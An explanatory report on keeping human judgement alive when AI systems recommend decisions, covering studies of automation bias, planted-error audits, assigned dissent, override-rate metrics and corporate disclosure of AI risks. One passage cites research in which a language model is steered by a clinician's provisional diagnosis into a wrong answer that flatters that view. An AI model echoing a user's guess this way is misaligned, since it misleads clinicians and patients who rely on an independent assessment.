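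In the armed forces, keeping juniors in analytical work conflicts with the smaller staffs that War on the Rocks proposes. A headquarters could have some junior officers draft their own estimate of a situation before they see the software's. This would save less time, but it would give the commander a second view and train the army's future experts. War on the Rocks also proposes trying out new staff designs in one headquarters, which could include a test of this arrangement.

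Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions, which suggests that hiring experts is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers chose the errors and made them frequent, so these figures do not measure how often a real product misleads radiologists.

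### Power

A rule protecting the right to refuse has to cover how managers treat reviewers who use it. It might let reviewers reject a recommendation or ask for more evidence without a supervisor's approval, and require the same one-line reason for accepting as for refusing. Managers would also have to treat a wrong refusal no more harshly than a wrong acceptance. The caseworker in the earlier example would then override the software whenever she thought it was more likely wrong than right, instead of only when she was 75% sure it was wrong.

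One named person should give the reasons for each decision in their own words and say what evidence would have changed the outcome. Someone who has read only the AI system's recommendation will find the second part difficult. A language model could write the explanation for them, so a superior or an auditor should sometimes ask them about it face to face.

Assigned dissent gives one person the job of arguing against the recommendation. That person gets the papers early enough to study them and presents the case before anyone else speaks. The role rotates so that nobody gets a reputation as an obstacle. The closest evidence comes from Tsuchiya and Baba, who found that a single dissenting adviser helped people keep right answers. However, their dissenter was software, and their participants had no boss in the room. A director who everyone knows is only playing a part may have less effect.

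### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who have information, time, competence and power may still accept whatever the software recommends. To prevent this, an organisation can have them record a decision and the main reason for it before they see its recommendation. They can change their decision afterwards, but the original stays on file.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 volunteers in Spain judged three fictional defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when volunteers saw it before giving their own judgement. The volunteers were laypeople, and each saw only one wrong assessment. Agudo and colleagues cite a similar result from Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants judged the ingredients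 of meals.

The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three measures meant to make them think for themselves failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

Reviewers should also avoid telling the model their first view. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's provisional diagnosis can steer a model to a wrong answer, which then appears to confirm the diagnosis. The paper suggests asking the model a neutral question and recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately, but it does not test either measure.

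In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, so the person gets no advice from the AI. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

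The gain came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with it 71% of the time. But when the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time, compared with only 47% for the second person.

Berger and colleagues' method was more accurate overall than advice because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. On these averages, it would be less accurate overall than advice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. It could also be a poor choice when the AI is usually right but its rare errors are disastrous. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at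 the case again.

### Prompts that force reflection

A long plan contains many judgements, so a reviewer may need help finding the doubtful ones. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people a language model's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

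Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work more demanding. Adding the "what if" question seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants rated that question as more helpful, so an organisation that lets staff choose the prompt could end up with the less effective one.

A military version might ask a planner to list the conditions the plan depends on, such as the tankers arriving by dawn, and then check the two least certain. Planning a campaign differs greatly from writing a news summary, but both involve approving steps that somebody else chose. Frequent prompts can wear people out. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, mentions alert fatigue among doctors and studies in which such prompts made automation bias worse.

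### Planted errors

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, someone outside the team takes old cases with known answers, adds errors to some of the recommendations and puts the cases in the review queue. Staff know that this happens but not when. The office stops each planted case before it affects anyone, then counts the errors reviewers caught and the sound recommendations they wrongly rejected.

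*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who rated teaching videos by planting errors in the outputs they reviewed. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest, so an office can make its reviewers look better by planting obvious mistakes.

The errors also need to vary in kind. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI-made analysis, three of which could be found only by comparing a claim with its evidence. Litvak's results suggest also including omissions.

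If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%, but if they catch four of ten, it could be from about 12% to 74%. A board that makes a dozen large decisions a year therefore can't measure its catch rate this way, though its members can practise on old deals with the names changed. An army should plant errors only in exercises, because a false target that reviewers missed in a real queue could get people killed.

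### An acquisition, from papers to vote

Suppose a company with seven directors is considering whether to buy a rival for €400 million. Management is in favour, and the board has software that summarises papers and recommends a decision.

Ten days before the meeting, the company secretary sends out the full papers without the software's summary. Five days later, each director returns a short note stating whether to buy the rival, the maximum price, the reasons, and what fact would change that view. The secretary then asks three models the same neutrally worded question several times each, and sends the directors all the answers. Meanwhile, one director works out an alternative that management did not propose, such as licensing the rival's technology.

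A different director opens the meeting with the case against the purchase. The board then lists the assumptions behind the purchase. The forecast depends on the rival's customers staying, so someone checks the contracts and finds that two customers, who account for a quarter of the rival's sales, can leave if the company is sold. This did not appear in any of the models' output. The board postpones the vote until management has spoken to both customers.

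Each director gives a reason when voting, and the minutes record each director's first view, final vote and what changed in between. The chair signs a statement of the board's reasons. A year later, the board compares the results with the forecast.

After 12 such proposals, the secretary has 84 first notes. Suppose that directors disagreed with the software's recommendation in 20 of them, but later voted with it in 19 of those cases. The software may have been right. But if the directors' only stated reason is that they "accepted the analysis", and nobody opened the contracts, according to the records, approval has probably become routine. First notes that arrive together in similar words would be another sign, since the directors may have asked the same chatbot.

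The notes raise the same legal worries as an AI record of a meeting. If the law allows, a board could keep them separate from the minutes and destroy them after an agreed period, but it would then lose part of the record of how its members decided.

### Measures to publish

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Count rejected recommendations | It can fall because the system improves or because people stop checking |
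| Overrides later judged right | An independent panel re-examines a random sample | It leaves out errors that reviewers accepted |
| Time per decision | Record it separately for approvals and refusals | An open file may go unread |
| Planted errors caught, with false alarms | Insert altered cases | Obvious errors raise the score |

An override rate alone doesn't show whether people are catching the wrong recommendations. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5%. The first office would end up with no errors if it overrode the 50 wrong ones, while the second would end up with 100 if it overrode 50 correct ones and accepted the 50 wrong ones.

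*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a less extreme version of this. Participants saw AI advice that was right 75% of the time, presented with varying amounts of detail. From the plainest display to the most detailed, the share of right advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had become readier to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. The overall override rate would have fallen from about 35% to 26%, which could be mistaken for growing confidence in a good system.

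A low rate of disagreement with a system can be a reason to investigate. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Officials may have been right to accept most of the low ratings, so anyone judging their work would need separate disagreement rates for high and low ratings.

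The ICO gives a similar reason for separating the results by outcome. A manager may consider a successful job applicant carefully but reject another with one click because of a low score. If 50 successful applicants get 30 minutes each and 950 others get five seconds each, the average is about 95 seconds, which is far from the time either group received.

The panel that judges overrides should also re-examine some accepted recommendations. An office that makes 50 overrides, 40 of them right, can report a success rate of 80% even if it also accepted 160 wrong recommendations and so detected only 20% of the errors. For armed forces, Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate failures. Such boards could also see detection rates that are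 classified.

### Costs and evasion

These methods take time. Berger and colleagues' method would require 220 to 490 extra human judgements for 1,000 cases. In a military emergency, a ten-minute delay to list assumptions could lead to deaths.

When a system is better than its reviewers, more human judgement can mean more errors, but it does not always. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether claims met the requirements for a court to rule against a party that had not responded. People without help did worse than the software on every requirement, but people with its help generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes. This evidence is closer to government work than most, although it is easier to judge whether someone has checked documents correctly against fixed requirements than whether they have made a good political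 choice.

Reviewers can also check cases that the software hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payment errors in the main US food-benefit programme. Reviewing only the cases flagged by the AI brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, even when it flagged every error it was able to detect. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised this to 27. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it suggests that checking unflagged cases is a better use of reviewers' time than approving files the software has already checked.

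Staff under pressure will find ways around the rules. They can copy a colleague's first note or write "I agree" as their reason, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that verification can become a formality. Leaders can also suspend the procedure, and checks that are only customary are the easiest to drop, as happened with the civilian-harm reviews before the Iran war. A rule could allow suspension only if a named person orders it in writing, with an end date and a later review of the decisions made during the suspension.

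### Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility

No organisation can afford the full procedure for everything, so it has to decide where to use it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Software decides, people check a sample and hear appeals | One person reviews |
| High stakes | One person judges first, with a date for reconsidering | Full procedure with dissent and an outside option |

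A parking permit belongs in the top left and a large acquisition in the bottom right. The two possible answers in a single case can also belong in different places. A commander who wrongly holds back from a strike can often order it the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on a school. So it makes sense to check much more carefully before accepting "strike" than "wait", except when waiting exposes troops to attack.

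A decision that an organisation can reverse may still have permanent consequences for the people affected. An office can easily restore a suspended benefit, but by then the family may have lost its home. Small decisions also add up. A single Robodebt letter might have looked low-stakes, but the scheme applied the same unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people. An organisation should therefore classify rules as well as individual decisions, and use the full procedure when it adopts or changes a rule that software will apply thousands of times.

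If software sorts decisions by their stakes, it determines which ones get human judgement. People therefore need to set the criteria and regularly examine some of the cases it labels low-stakes.

### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can learn very little about whether companies use any of these methods. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, and from 100 chosen at random from the next 900, for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. One was "loss of human agency", as defined in their earlier survey of experts.

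Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, all of them among the 18 in the information sector. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies did, and neither did any of the 100 smaller companies. These results give an estimate of 0.4% for the largest 1,000 companies, though the true figure could be as high as about 3%. Six of the 100 largest acknowledged overreliance on AI or its unsafe use, and 41 acknowledged discrimination.

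A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing about it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some action on AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to connect it to a particular risk. The study therefore shows only that an investor reading the other 96 companies' public documents would not learn of the loss of human judgement as a risk, not that those companies ignore it. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly listed.

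Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and what they do about each. They point out that after the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. Unlike emissions, human judgement has no agreed unit of measurement. A company could easily manipulate the rate at which its staff override the AI. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be harder to manipulate, provided that an outside auditor chose the errors.
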